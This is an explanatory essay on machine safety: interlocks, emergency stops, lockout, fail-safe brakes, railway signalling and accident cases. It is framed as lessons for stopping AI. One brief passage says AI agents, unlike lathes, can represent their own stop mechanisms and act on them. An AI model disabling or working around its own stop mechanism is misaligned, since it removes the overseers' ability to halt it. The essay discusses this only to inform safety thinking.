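# Stopping machines: interlocks, emergency stops, tampering, and what they teach about controlling AI

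## Interlocks, emergency stops and safe states: the basic ideas

An interlock is a device that keeps a dangerous machine from running under set conditions, usually while a door or cover is open. Engineers use it alongside emergency stops, lockable power switches and automatic shutdown systems wherever a machine can injure people faster than they can react. Railways and steam engines had such protections in the nineteenth century. Factories, chemical plants and nuclear reactors have them now, and in the past decade researchers have begun to ask what the equivalent would be for AI.

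The vocabulary is easiest to learn on one machine, such as a lathe. A lathe grips a piece of metal, spins it at high speed and presses a cutting tool against it. WorkSafe Victoria, an Australian state regulator, says the most common causes of death and injury on metal lathes include clothing getting caught in moving parts, such as the chuck (the rotating clamp that holds the work), and blows from loose objects, including swarf (metal shavings). In February 2026 a British court fined Somers Forge £750,000 after a lathe entangled and killed an employee. *Forging company fined over death of employee entangled in lathe* (2026), the announcement by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists preventing access to the moving parts as one of the measures for that lathe. Many newer lathes take their instructions from a computer file, a method known as computer numerical control (CNC), and cut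 behind a sliding door.

### Four ways to stop a lathe

The ordinary stop button on a lathe's control panel sends a request to the controller, the computer that drives the spindle and the tools. The controller then ends the cycle in an orderly way. Nearly every stop happens like this. But if the controller has crashed, pressing the button may do nothing. And after a normal stop, the lathe is ready to start again on the next command, wherever that command comes from.

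The door is a guard. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), the general machine safety standard ISO 12100 from the International Organization for Standardization, defines a guard as a "physical barrier, designed as part of the machine to provide protection". A door on its own protects only while someone keeps it shut, so an interlock adds protection for when it is open. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the third edition of the interlock standard ISO 14119, defines an interlock as a mechanical, electrical or other device that keeps "hazardous machine functions" from operating in specified circumstances, usually while a guard is open.

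On the lathe, a part fixed to the door acts on a switch fixed to the frame, and the switch signals to the control system whether the door is closed. While the door is open, no start command takes effect. If someone opens it during a cut, the machine receives a stop command. After the door is closed again, the lathe stays stopped until it receives a new start command. Because a heavy chuck takes time to come to rest, someone who opens the door and reaches in quickly may touch it while it is still turning. The European Union's Machinery Regulation therefore also requires a guard lock, which holds the door shut until the risk has ceased, wherever an operator could otherwise reach the danger zone before then.

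An interlock responds to the position of a door and does not detect where the operator's hands are. If a worker has climbed inside a large machine and a colleague slides the door shut, the interlock does not protect the worker.

The emergency stop is the red button for when something has already gone wrong. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the standard ISO 13850, defines it as a function meant to avert or reduce a hazard and started by "a single human action". It must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, but it must not impair other protections, such as the release of trapped people. It must stay in effect until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not start the machine. ISO also rightly requires that the design let a person press the button without having to think about the consequences first, though this demands a lot of the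 engineer.

An emergency stop works only if somebody notices the danger, decides to act and reaches the button. When a sleeve is caught in a chuck, there is little time to do this. ISO therefore treats the emergency stop as a complement to guards and forbids its use as a substitute for them. Under the same standard, it does not count as protection against unexpected start-up. A mechanic who presses the button and then reaches into the lathe has stopped the machine but has not disconnected it from its energy supply.

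The isolator does that job. *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, a rule of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), describes an energy isolating device as a mechanical device that physically prevents the transmission or release of energy, such as a disconnect switch or a line valve. The rule expressly excludes push buttons and selector switches. Lockout means putting a lock on the isolator so that nobody can operate it until the lock comes off. The worker shuts the machine down, isolates it, and applies a lock that identifies its owner. The worker then releases or restrains any remaining energy (a raised slide can fall, a hydraulic clamp can stay under pressure) and checks that the isolation has worked before touching anything.

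A mechanic needs the lock even on a machine with an interlocked door, because the interlock can fail. At H&E Knowles, a British firm, a press that formed metal sheets into wheelbarrows started while a maintenance engineer was trying to repair it, and crushed his head. According to HRreview's *Lapsed inspection regime costs company £25,000*, the press should not have been able to run with its door open, but the faulty interlock did not detect that it was. A locked isolator does not depend on the interlock. But it is no use in the other situations, because it takes time to apply and a lathe cannot make anything while it is locked out.

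None of these devices can replace the others. ISO's *Machine tools safety* (2025), a draft standard for lathes, sets separate requirements for emergency stop, safety-related stopping, unexpected start-up and manual reset. The devices also differ in who may use them. Anyone near the lathe may press the emergency stop, but OSHA allows only authorised employees who are doing the servicing to apply lockout. The recognised power to order or carry out a stop is called stop authority. People on a factory floor usually don't need the term because it is clear who has that power.

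### Safe states and fail-safe design

A safe state is a condition in which a stopped system can remain without causing harm. For the lathe, this means that the spindle is at rest and the tools stay where they are. Under ISO's definition of an interlocking guard, opening the guard on a running machine gives a command "to bring the machine to a safe state".

Reaching a safe state can require keeping parts of a machine switched on. Some machines hold the workpiece with a magnetic chuck, and if the magnet lost its current while the spindle was still turning, the workpiece could fly off. ISO notes for this reason that magnetic chucks and brakes may have to keep working during an emergency stop. The designer therefore has to know what the safe state is before building the stop, and for some systems this is difficult to determine. An aircraft in flight, for example, cannot reach a safe state by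 cutting its engines.

A fail-safe system is built so that a foreseen fault, such as loss of power or signal, leads to the safe state. If the lathe's door switch passes a current only while the door is closed, a broken wire has the same effect as an open door, and the machine stops. European Union law requires interlocked guards to follow this principle, so that a missing or failed component prevents starting or stops the hazardous functions.

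A fail-safe design reduces dangerous failures but does not eliminate them, so the wording in ISO (1992), "fail-safe condition (minimized failure to danger)", is accurate. If the contacts in the door switch weld together, the current keeps flowing with the door open and the lathe will run. Designers can guard against this fault by adding a second switch or a mechanism that forces the contacts apart, but only if they anticipate it. The 2010 standard does not list "fail-safe" among its definitions, only the opposite, "failure to danger", which ISO defines as any malfunction in the machinery or its power supply that increases the risk.

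### Control and protection

The devices on the lathe fall into two groups. Control devices run the machine by reading the program, turning the spindle and moving the tool. Protective devices stop it when control fails or when a person enters a dangerous area. Engineers keep the two groups separate because a faulty controller cannot reliably detect its own faults. The first cause of unexpected start-up that ISO lists is a start command resulting from a failure in the control system or an outside influence on it. If the door switch were just another input to the same faulty program, the fault that started the spindle could also disable the protection.

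Separating the protection from the controller makes it less likely that both will fail together. Suppose a controller makes a dangerous error once in ten years, and the protection fails on one in a hundred of the occasions when it is needed (its probability of failure on demand). If the two failures are independent, they happen together about once in a thousand years. If a single broken component can cause both, they happen together as often as that component breaks. This is called common-cause failure. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of the general standard, defines it as failures of several items, otherwise considered independent of one another, that result from a single cause.

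There are also more practical reasons. People change a lathe's program for every new part, but its protection should do the same few things for years, so that someone can understand and check it completely. Control faults also show up quickly, usually by spoiling the work within minutes, whereas a fault in a door interlock may stay hidden for months because no one opens the door at the wrong moment. Protection that rarely acts therefore needs a proof test, which is a periodic test to reveal hidden faults.

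A lathe's safety functions are seldom completely separate from its ordinary controls. Under ISO's definition, an interlocking guard works "together with the control system of the machine", and stricter design rules apply to what the standards call the safety-related parts of that system. Chemical plants commonly go further and install a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and valves and automatically brings the plant to a safe state.

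### The two errors of a stop

Any stop can fail to act when there is danger, as happened with the wheelbarrow press, or act when there is none, which engineers call a spurious stop.

Reducing missed stops tends to increase needless ones, and vice versa. A fail-safe door switch, for example, stops the machine whenever a wire breaks or a connector comes loose, so these faults cause needless stops rather than dangerous failures to stop. On a single lathe, this is nearly always worthwhile. The benefit is less clear where machines work together, because a needless stop can itself be dangerous. ISO accepts that one emergency stop need not cover a whole linked line if stopping all of it could create additional hazards or affect production unnecessarily.

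More often, a needless stop is just annoying, but the annoyance gives operators a reason to disable the safeguard. If a worn door switch halts a lathe ten times a shift, for two minutes each time, the operator sits through 2,200 stops over 220 shifts and loses more than seventy hours. Quite possibly none of those stops prevented an injury, and the operator has learned that a stop means a bad switch. An operator doesn't have to be reckless to disable it, because doing so brings immediate relief, and the accident it risks will probably not happen this week.

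Needless stops only partly explain tampering. Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory studied tampering on CNC machines for two years and singled out poor machine design, according to *Why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks* (2013). A door that works as designed creates the same temptation as a faulty one if it stops the lathe every time the operator needs a closer look at the cut.

### How protection is lost

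Quite apart from faults, people remove protection, and they do it in three ways that call for different remedies.

Defeating an interlock, or tampering with it in everyday language, is something the machine's users do. ISO defines defeat as a reasonably foreseeable action, by hand or with readily available objects, that makes an interlock inoperative or bypasses it, so that the machine runs in a way its designer did not intend or without the necessary protection. Because the action is foreseeable, part of the duty to prevent it falls on the designer, and the standard devotes a clause to reducing the motivation to defeat interlocks.

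WorkNest reports that someone at Hyspec Engineering had overridden the interlocks on a CNC lathe so that it would run with its doors open. The rotating bar caught an apprentice's clothing, and the company was fined £80,000. *Engineering firm prosecuted for guard interlock failings* describes another British case, in which a machinist nearly lost a finger in a milling machine whose door switch had been deliberately disabled for at least two years. A machine with a disabled interlock still cuts metal normally, so the fault doesn't show up in production. Inspectors still find such failings. SafeWork SA's *The importance of guarding on Computer Numerical Control (CNC) Machines* (2026), a factsheet from the South Australian regulator, counts 15 statutory notices for missing or overridden guarding in the first four months of an inspection campaign.

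A bypass is an authorised, temporary suspension of a safety device for testing or repair. WorkSafe New Zealand's *CNC computer numerical control machining centre*, for instance, allows operators to try out a new program with the door open, provided the machine runs slowly. The terms overlap, since ISO's definition of defeat contains the verb "bypasses", but a bypass has someone responsible for it and is meant to end. Problems arise when nobody ends it, for example because a repair runs past a shift change and the person who knew about the suspended interlock goes home. The lathe is then in the same physical condition as one that somebody has tampered with, except that the records may show everything in order. South Australian law requires companies to refit a machine's guards before restarting it, and SafeWork SA warns of penalties of up to $30,000 for those that don't.

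A hostile attack is different in kind from a random fault because the attacker wants the protection to fail. An attacker can wait until the protection is needed, and can disable control and protection together, so risk estimates that assume the two fail independently no longer hold. An attacker can also work remotely if a stolen credential (a password or digital key that lets software use an account or service) gives access to the control system.

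Machine safety standards have been slow to address this. The 2010 standard calls for designers to consider misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour", a phrase that describes a hurried machinist better than a saboteur. The draft revision, planned for publication in 2027, adds a subclause on cybersecurity, which ISO defines as measures to protect a machine's control system against unauthorised access or attack that can result in a hazardous situation. It also adds the "self-evolving behaviour" of artificial intelligence to its provisions on identifying hazards.

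An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it take actions as well as produce text. AI agents also belong in a discussion of stopping machines because they can represent their own stop mechanisms and act on that representation. A lathe has no representation of its door switch, so a person has to be the one who disables the switch.

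## Steam and railways: the first protections that worked by default, 1840s to 1930s

People disabled safety devices long before machine tools had door switches. On a steam locomotive, the device was the safety valve, a lid held shut over an opening in the boiler by a spring or weight. When the steam pushes up harder than the spring or weight pushes down, the lid lifts and steam escapes until the pressure has dropped, without anyone having to read a gauge or make a decision. For example, a four-square-inch lid under a 400-pound load opens at 100 pounds per square inch (psi).

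Spring valves are nearly as old as the locomotive. The Science Museum Group's *Safety valve, Hackworth-type* records one that Timothy Hackworth fitted to the Royal George in 1827. A crew could defeat such a valve by tightening the spring, which let the boiler hold steam at a higher pressure. The pistons then pushed harder and the engine pulled better, up to the pressure at which the boiler burst. Crews did sometimes adjust the valves for more power, according to the Science Museum Group's *Safety valve*. The temptation was in one respect worse than with a lathe door, because disabling a door switch saves time, but tightening the spring made the engine itself more powerful.

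John Ramsbottom's valve of the mid-1850s made this much harder. *The Locomotive Of Today*, a handbook from the steam era, describes two hollow pillars rising from the boiler, each closed at the top by a valve. A single spring pulls down a lever that lies across both valves. If someone leans on one end of the lever to hold a valve shut, the lever tilts and takes load off the other valve, which opens. Engine builders also put metal collars under the fastenings to stop anyone from screwing them down further. A driver could still let steam off early, but the handbook says the means of raising the limit "are easily detected". The museum calls Ramsbottom's valve "tamper proof", but the handbook's phrase, "difficult to tamper with", is probably more accurate, since a crew with tools and time could presumably still have altered it.

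### Interlocking points and signals

Points are the movable rails that steer a train from one track to another. On a mechanically worked railway, a signalman moves the points and signals by pulling levers in a signal box. Some combinations of lever positions can cause a crash, such as a clear signal over points that lie the wrong way, or clear signals that send two trains to the same spot. Interlocking physically prevents the signalman from setting those combinations. In a common design, each lever moves a notched bar beneath the floor, and pulling one lever slides pieces of metal into the notches of other bars, which locks their levers in place.

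The Ministry of Transport's *Requirements for Passenger Lines and Recommendations for Goods Lines* (1928) sets out what British interlocking had to achieve. To send a train through a junction, the signalman first sets the points and, where necessary, bolts them. The signal lever will not move until he has done so. While the signal is clear, the points stay locked, and so does every other signal that could let a second train collide with the first. Putting the signal back to danger unlocks them.

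With this sequence alone, a signalman could still return the signal to danger as soon as the engine had passed it, and then move the points under the carriages. The Ministry therefore required a locking bar or an equivalent device at points where the track divided ahead of a passenger train. The bar lies alongside the rail and has to move before the bolt will withdraw, but it can't move while a wheel is over it. The Ministry specified a bar longer than the greatest distance between neighbouring axles, so that at least one wheel is always over it while the train passes. It also required signals to show danger if their mechanism failed in any way.

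Mechanical interlocking checks levers against each other and does not detect trains. A signalman who has forgotten a train standing at the platform can still set a route into the back of it that the interlocking allows. The Ministry asked for adequate arrangements to remind signalmen of standing vehicles, and described the track circuit as one of them. A track circuit passes a current through the rails. A train's axles short-circuit it, and the loss of current can lock the signal behind the train at danger. A broken wire also interrupts the current, so it has the same effect. But none of these arrangements stops a driver who runs past a signal at danger.

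### Brakes that apply themselves

The simplest way to brake a whole train with air is to pump air from the locomotive through a pipe into cylinders under every car, but if the pipe breaks, the brakes don't work. In the automatic air brake, which the American engineer George Westinghouse developed in the 1870s, a fall in pipe pressure applies the brakes.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (TSB) explains how a train's air brakes work in *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*. A compressor on the locomotive keeps a pipe along the whole train at about 90 psi, and each car carries its own reservoir of air. To brake, the driver lets air out of the pipe. The drop in pressure causes a valve on each car to let air from the car's reservoir into the brake cylinder, which presses the brake shoes against the wheels. Restoring the pressure releases the brakes. If the train comes apart, the pipe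 opens, its pressure collapses and both parts of the train brake with the air they already carry.

British law soon required this property explicitly. The *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* empowered the Board of Trade, the department then responsible for railways, to order companies to interlock their points and signals. The Board could also order the block system, which normally admits only one train at a time to each stretch of line, and continuous brakes on passenger trains. These brakes had to be "self-applying" if their action along the train was interrupted, and both the driver and the guards had to be able to apply them. The Act also required the brakes to be in regular daily use, which in effect proof-tested them constantly.

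The US Congress followed four years later with the Safety Appliance Act of 1893. From January 1898, an interstate train needed power brakes on enough cars for the engineer to control its speed without brakemen working the hand brakes. Cars also needed couplers that joined on impact and that workers could release without going between the cars. The penalty was $100 per violation, though the Interstate Commerce Commission could extend the deadlines. The fine probably persuaded railroads less than a clause that let a railroad with properly braked cars refuse unequipped ones from connecting lines. Unlike the British Act, the American Act did not require brakes that applied themselves when the equipment failed.

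An automatic brake does not help if the driver collapses with the controls set for full speed. The dead man's handle, which spread with electric trains in the early twentieth century, is a control the driver has to keep pressed. Letting go cuts the power and applies the brakes. But an unconscious driver's weight may hold the handle down, and an inattentive driver will still keep it pressed. Later locomotives therefore often have a vigilance device. The version TSB describes sounds alarms and then applies the brakes if the driver neither resets it nor moves the controls within a set time.

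### Detonators and the authority to stop

When a train stalled where the fixed signals could not protect it, the crew had to warn the next driver. They used detonators, which Edward Alfred Cowper had invented in 1841. These small explosive charges clip to the rail and go off under a wheel. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study that compares railway stops with the control of AI agents, quotes the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book on how to lay them. The guard at the rear had to go back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box first. He had to place one detonator at a quarter of a mile, one at half a mile, and three more, ten yards apart, at three-quarters of a mile or beyond.

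A driver who ran over a detonator had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If no further signal followed, the silence "must be considered equal to the exhibition of a Danger Signal". Perez reads this as a default under which a breakdown in communication meant stop, but the default applied only after the first explosion. If the guard was injured or never walked back, the following driver heard nothing and had no reason to brake.

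The rules gave many railway workers the authority to stop trains. Engine-drivers, guards, gatekeepers and fog-signalmen all had to carry detonators on duty, and any of them could place a danger signal on the line. Whoever saw an obstruction could therefore stop a train without first finding the signalman. Trains sometimes stopped needlessly as a result, which on a railway of that period usually meant delay.

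The rule book of 1933 kept the same distances. As trains became faster, they needed more room to stop, and the guard's walk became impractically long. Crews now warn the signalman by radio or lineside telephone, or they clip a wire across both rails. The wire has the same effect on the track circuit as a train, so the signals behind go to danger automatically. British rules in force since June 2026 keep detonators only on a trial basis, according to Perez.

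### Passenger alarms and Holland Park

The UK Parliament's *Regulation of Railways Act, 1868* gave passengers a weaker power than the staff had. It required "efficient means of communication" between passengers and crew on trains that ran more than twenty miles without stopping. It set penalties for companies that failed to provide it and for passengers who used it without good reason.

Enforcement was weak. According to Hansard, the parliamentary record, the minister, John Bright, told the House of Commons in August 1869 that every line under the Act now had some system. He said the approved types were three that used ropes and one that was probably electric. Hansard also records that in 1875 Sir Charles Adderley admitted that only three companies had systems approved by the Board of Trade, and that he did not intend to take the others to court while a Royal Commission was considering the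 question.

By 1933 the alarm handle did more than the Act required, and its label instructed passengers to pull it "to stop train". On current trains, Perez explains, the alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who chooses where to stop.

An immediate stop can leave passengers somewhere more dangerous. *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, gives the governing principle that "an emergency on a train is best dealt with in a station". In a deep tunnel, passengers who get out may fall into the gap beside the train or touch a live rail, and they are harder for staff and fire crews to reach. A halted train can also trap the one behind it. Misuse is another problem with alarms that apply the brakes directly. Perez cites the operator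 Greater Anglia, which counted 219 malicious alarms in 2018 and more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or nearly nineteen minutes per alarm.

On 25 August 2013, a crowded train left the platform at Holland Park with smoke coming from a faulty motor. A passenger pulled an alarm after the train had moved about five metres. Most of the train was still at the platform, so the emergency brake came on, as the designers intended. But the front of the leading car was already in the tunnel, so the rules required the driver to investigate before opening the doors. They would have reversed that order if the whole train had been at the platform.

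The driver opened a voice link to one car and asked what was wrong. Passengers shouted that there was a fire, but the driver heard "fight". Over almost three minutes, passengers set off seven alarms in all. The driver had trained only for alarms from a single car and thought the repeated sounding was one alarm that kept timing out. The driver then left the cab to investigate, without a radio and without addressing the whole train. Control room staff watched on camera as people climbed out, but could not reach the driver.

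The first passenger climbed out between two cars about 100 seconds after the stop. About thirteen people, including children, reached the platform that way before the driver opened the doors, just under four minutes after the stop. Nobody reported an injury. RAIB concluded that the passengers were at virtually no risk from fire, so the climb was the greater danger.

Perez's view that the stop mechanism worked and the arrangements around it failed is a little generous to the equipment. The brake worked, but the cab display did not show which car the driver was talking to, and pressing the talkback button again cut off the conversation in progress. When the driver acknowledged an alarm, the words "driver aware" appeared only below the handle in the car where the alarm was raised. Passengers elsewhere were stopped behind locked doors, with smoke in the air and no sign that anyone was responding.

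RAIB recommended a review of the alarm's design. London Underground carried one out and proposed no further action, according to RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status*. In May 2023 an alarm stopped another smoky train partly in the tunnel at Clapham Common, and about 100 of some 500 passengers climbed out (RAIB, *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common*, 2024). Chief Inspector Andrew Hall noted that staff training had used Holland Park as an example for several years (RAIB, 2024). Two of the three recommendations made after Clapham Common were still open in April 2025, according to a letter from the rail regulator (Stewart, *RAIB Report*, 2025).

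### Lac-Mégantic

Seven weeks before Holland Park, a parked train ran away and killed 47 people in Quebec. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer working alone used the automatic brakes to stop a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, above the town of Lac-Mégantic. To park it for the night, the engineer set the independent brakes, a separate air system that acts only on the locomotives, tightened seven hand brakes and then released the automatic brakes.

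Canadian rules required that the hand brakes alone hold a parked train, and that the crew test this. The engineer did the test with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so it didn't show whether the hand brakes were enough. The railway's table required at least nine hand brakes, but TSB's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* estimates that between 17 and 26 were needed. Applying nine would therefore not have held the train, but a proper test would have shown that more were needed.

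Shortly before midnight the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, in keeping with railway instructions. The other four locomotives were already off, so this left no compressor running. Air began to leak from the brakes at about 1 psi a minute. The railway had sent a track foreman who had no background in operating locomotives. The foreman and the firefighters discussed the train's condition with the traffic controller and left.

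The forces that TSB calculated show how the margin disappeared:

| Force in pounds | Independent brakes at full pressure | When the train began to roll |
|---|---|---|
| Seven hand brakes | 48,600 | 48,600 |
| Locomotives' independent air brakes | 215,500 | 97,400 |
| Total | 264,100 | 146,000 |
| Needed to hold the train | about 146,700 | about 146,700 |

The train began to roll just before one in the morning, an hour after the shutdown. It covered 7.2 miles, reached 65 miles an hour and derailed near the centre of town, where the oil caught fire.

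The automatic brake, the classic fail-safe device, did not come on. Its valves respond only when pressure drops by roughly 3 psi a minute or more, and this leak was slower. In one of the TSB's tests, technicians drained 80 psi from a car's brake pipe over 75 minutes without the brakes coming on. The valves need some tolerance because every pipe leaks a little, and more sensitive valves would keep stopping trains needlessly. But that tolerance made the brake fail-safe only against a burst pipe, not a slow leak. The TSB concluded that if the brakes had come on automatically, they would likely have held the train until morning.

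The vigilance device could also have applied the brakes. On most locomotives, cutting power to the device applies them. On this one, a previous owner had connected the device directly to the battery, so it stayed powered when the firefighters opened the breakers. Investigators tested eight of the railway's locomotives and found that opening the breakers did not apply the brakes on five. No rule required locomotives to brake when the breakers were opened, so nobody had to check for this during shop inspections.

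Shutting down the engine was the right response to the fire, but it removed the air supply that was holding the train. A train on a slope needs a safe state that lasts without a running engine, which is why the railway's instructions told crews not to depend on air brakes. The protection against this failure was therefore a rule that one tired or hurried person could get wrong. The siding next to the train had a more reliable protection called a derail, a metal block on the rail that throws runaway cars off the track before they reach the main line, but the train stood on the main line, which had no derail.

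TSB (2014) called for additional physical defences against runaways. Those its investigators described included wheel chocks, portable derails and a clamp that opens the brake pipe if a parked train moves. Perez reports that Transport Canada, the federal transport department, had by then ordered railways not to leave locomotives unattended on a main track when coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods.

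## Guards, emergency stops and lockout in factories

Unlike trains, many factory machines need a worker beside them to put material in and take the product out. Protecting these workers is harder than fencing off a hazard, because they have to reach into the dangerous area to do their job.

The earliest rules dealt with parts that nobody needed to touch. Britain's Factory Act of 1844 required mill owners to fence flywheels and the gearing that carried power from the engine to the machines. A fixed guard, bolted or welded in place, suits such parts well. It has no switch that can fail, and it tends to stay on because only a maintenance fitter needs to get behind it.

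It suits a power press much less well. A press shapes sheet metal by driving one half of a tool, the die, down onto the other half, and on a hand-fed press the operator places a piece of metal between the halves before each stroke. American regulators first tried to keep hands out altogether, under a rule known as "no hands in die". According to Oregon OSHA's *Mechanical Power Presses*, the federal agency dropped the rule in December 1974 because it had not made presses free of hazards, redundant guards and backup devices had not made them much safer, and there were doubts about whether industry could comply. Keeping hands out remained a goal for industry.

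The alternative is to let hands in only while the machine cannot hurt them. An interlocked door works for machines that someone opens a few times an hour, but it is too slow for a press that someone loads every few seconds. Such a press needs protection that detects hands or keeps them occupied away from the danger area.

Current rules differ in scope and legal force. OSHA's *Mechanical power presses* is binding American law, but it excludes hydraulic presses, forging hammers and several other machines that can also crush a hand. ISO's standards cover machinery in general and are voluntary, though manufacturers commonly use them to show that they comply with European Union machinery law. They include ISO 14119 on interlocks, ISO 13850 on emergency stops and ISO 13855 (2024) on where to place safeguards. If ISO has a standard for a particular kind of machine, that standard takes precedence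 over the general ones.

### From the door to the motor

In an interlock, the part on the door, such as a cam, a metal tongue or a magnet, is called the actuator. It operates a position switch on the frame, which sends a signal to the logic, a safety relay or small dedicated controller. The logic controls the contactor, a heavy-duty switch in the motor's power supply. The contactor stays closed only while current flows through its coil. When the logic cuts that current, a spring opens the contactor and the motor loses power.

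Each link can fail in a way that leaves the motor running. In an ordinary switch, a spring separates the contacts, but it may be too weak to pull them apart if a surge of current has welded them together. ISO therefore defines "direct opening action", in which the switch's mechanism separates the contacts through rigid parts, so that the person opening the door supplies the force to break the weld.

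This works only if the door pushes the switch as it opens. If the cam has worn down or the switch has come loose, the door may open without touching it. A second switch, mounted the opposite way, covers that fault. The closed door holds it down and the opening door releases it, so a worn cam has the same effect as an open door. The second switch relies on a spring, so it is vulnerable to welded contacts, which the first one resists. ISO gives such combinations as examples of how to prevent common-cause failure. Two identical switches would offer less protection, since the same wear could disable both.

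Designers often duplicate the rest of the chain as well. Two switches send separate signals to the logic, which controls two contactors in series, so either contactor alone can cut the power. But duplication hides faults. If one contactor welds shut, the other still stops the motor, and production carries on as usual even though stopping the machine now depends on a single contactor.

The logic therefore has to monitor both channels by comparing the two door signals and checking before each start that both contactors have opened. If the signals disagree or a contactor has not opened, the machine will not restart. Each opening of the door thus serves as a proof test. A door that opens twenty times a shift gets twenty tests, but a fault on a maintenance hatch that opens once a year can stay hidden for most of that year.

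Monitoring can also fail when several doors share the same pair of wires. Suppose opening either door A or door B should interrupt both channels, but one contact at door A has short-circuited. When someone opens door A, only one channel is interrupted. The machine stops, and the logic blocks a restart because the channels don't match. Looking for the problem, the operator opens and closes door B, which interrupts and restores both channels correctly. The logic registers a valid cycle and clears the fault, and the machine runs again with only one working contact at door A. Engineers call this fault masking. ISO previously covered it in a separate technical report, but the 2024 edition of the standard requires that it be evaluated.

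### Five types and three levels of coding

ISO sorts interlocks by how the switch senses the door and by whether the actuator is coded, meaning specially made to operate a particular switch.

| Type | How it senses the guard | Coded actuator | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mechanical contact | No | Cam or hinge switch |
| 2 | Mechanical contact | Yes | Shaped metal tongue |
| 3 | Without contact | No | Proximity switch |
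| 4 | Without contact | Yes | Radio-frequency (RFID) tag |
| 5 | Transfer of a trapped key | Uses keys instead | Door lock with a key-operated power switch |

Mechanical switches can force welded contacts apart, but they wear, and the standard has a subclause on dust in Types 2 and 5. Contactless switches don't wear this way because their parts don't touch, but they have no lever to separate welded contacts, so they depend more on electronics that detect their own faults.

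Coding makes it harder to operate a door switch with something other than the door. An uncoded proximity switch may respond to any suitable object, whereas a coded one requires a matching actuator. Low-level coding has 1 to 9 variations, medium-level has 10 to 1,000, and high-level has more than 1,000. An actuator from another machine in the same workshop may well match if there are only nine variations, but this is unlikely if there are several thousand.

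High-level coding does not stop someone with a matching spare actuator from defeating an interlock. ISO counts spare actuators of every type among the "readily available objects" that designers must expect people to use for this purpose. A large number of codes therefore gives less protection than it appears to unless somebody also controls the spares. Coding also does not address workers' reasons for defeating interlocks, which mostly come from how they have to work with the machine.

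### Locks and trapped keys

A door needs a lock as well as a switch if a person could reach the moving parts before the machine stops. A switch may be enough if the spindle stops in a fifth of a second and sits half a metre behind the door, but the door needs a lock if the spindle coasts for thirty seconds.

With guard locking, the machine cannot start until the door is closed and locked. In practice, the control system releases the lock after a sensor has confirmed that the machine has stopped or a timer has run out.

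The designer also has to decide what the lock does in a power cut. If an electromagnet holds the door shut, the door unlocks while the spindle may still be turning. If a spring holds it shut and the magnet only releases it, the door stays locked, which protects people outside but could trap someone inside. Since no single setting is fail-safe for people both inside and outside, ISO uses supplementary releases, including an escape release.

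Type 5, the trapped-key system, is useful where people go inside a machine. A worker must turn the power off to take the key out of the power switch, and the switch will not turn on again without the key. The same key opens the gate, and the gate's lock then holds the key until the gate is shut. For machines that keep moving after the power is off, a timed unit can delay the release of the key. Since nobody can open the gate while the machine has power, ISO does not require this kind of guard to send a stop command.

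The system can also release a second key, the personnel key, which the worker carries inside. While this key is out of the lock, the first key stays trapped and nobody outside can restart the machine. This protects a worker if a colleague shuts them in by mistake, provided the worker has taken the key and nobody has an uncontrolled spare or master key.

### How far away a light curtain must stand

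A light curtain replaces the door with a row of light beams between two posts. When a hand interrupts a beam, the machine receives a stop command. The beams do not hold the hand back, so the curtain has to stand far enough away for the machine to stop before the hand arrives. In ISO 13855, ISO (2024) calls this the separation distance, S, and the current formula is

S = (K × T) + D + Z

K is the person's approach speed, and T is the time from the interruption of the beam until the machine is safe. D is how far a hand or arm can reach past the curtain before the curtain detects it. Z covers other uncertainties, such as measurement errors.

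If a machine needs 0.5 seconds to stop, a hand moving at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the light curtain must stand at least 0.8 metres from the danger, before adding D and Z. The 0.5 seconds must include the response times of the curtain, the logic and the contactor as well as the braking time. If it covers only the braking and the electronics take another 0.05 seconds, the curtain is 8 centimetres too close.

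According to *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a summary by the safety equipment maker Pilz, the standard assumes that hands move at 2.0 metres per second and people walk at 1.6. The designer may use 1.6 for hands if the distance calculated at 2.0 is more than 500 millimetres, but the resulting distance must still be at least 500. In the example, the distance at 2.0 is one metre, so the designer may use 1.6. For a machine that stops in 0.2 seconds, the distance at 2.0 is 400 millimetres before supplements, so the designer must use 2.0 unless the supplements add more than 100.

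The supplements can be larger than the basic distance. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, works through the case of a robot that takes 0.3 seconds to stop. In that time, a person approaching at 1.6 metres per second covers 480 millimetres. A sensor that reliably detects objects 55 millimetres thick can miss a hand and forearm, which adds 388 millimetres, and smaller supplements bring the total to 973 millimetres. If the sensor detects only objects of 70 millimetres or more, a whole outstretched arm may get through before the sensor detects the person, and the total rises to 1,450 millimetres. The slightly coarser sensor therefore adds nearly half a metre to the required distance. People who keep setting off a badly fitted zone have an incentive to bypass it.

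The American rule is simpler. OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool* gives the minimum safety distance as 63 inches (1.6 metres) per second multiplied by the press's stopping time. A press that stops in half a second therefore needs 31.5 inches. OSHA notes that the formula omits the response times of the controls and the sensor, how far a hand can penetrate the curtain, and an allowance for changes in braking. The American industry standard adds all of these, so a press can satisfy the legal formula with its curtain closer than the industry standard would allow.

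Brakes also wear. If the stopping time rises from 0.5 to 0.6 seconds, a hand travels 16 centimetres further before the machine stops, although the curtain still works and nothing looks different. OSHA recommends a stop-time measuring device partly because repeated measurements show whether the original distance is still long enough.

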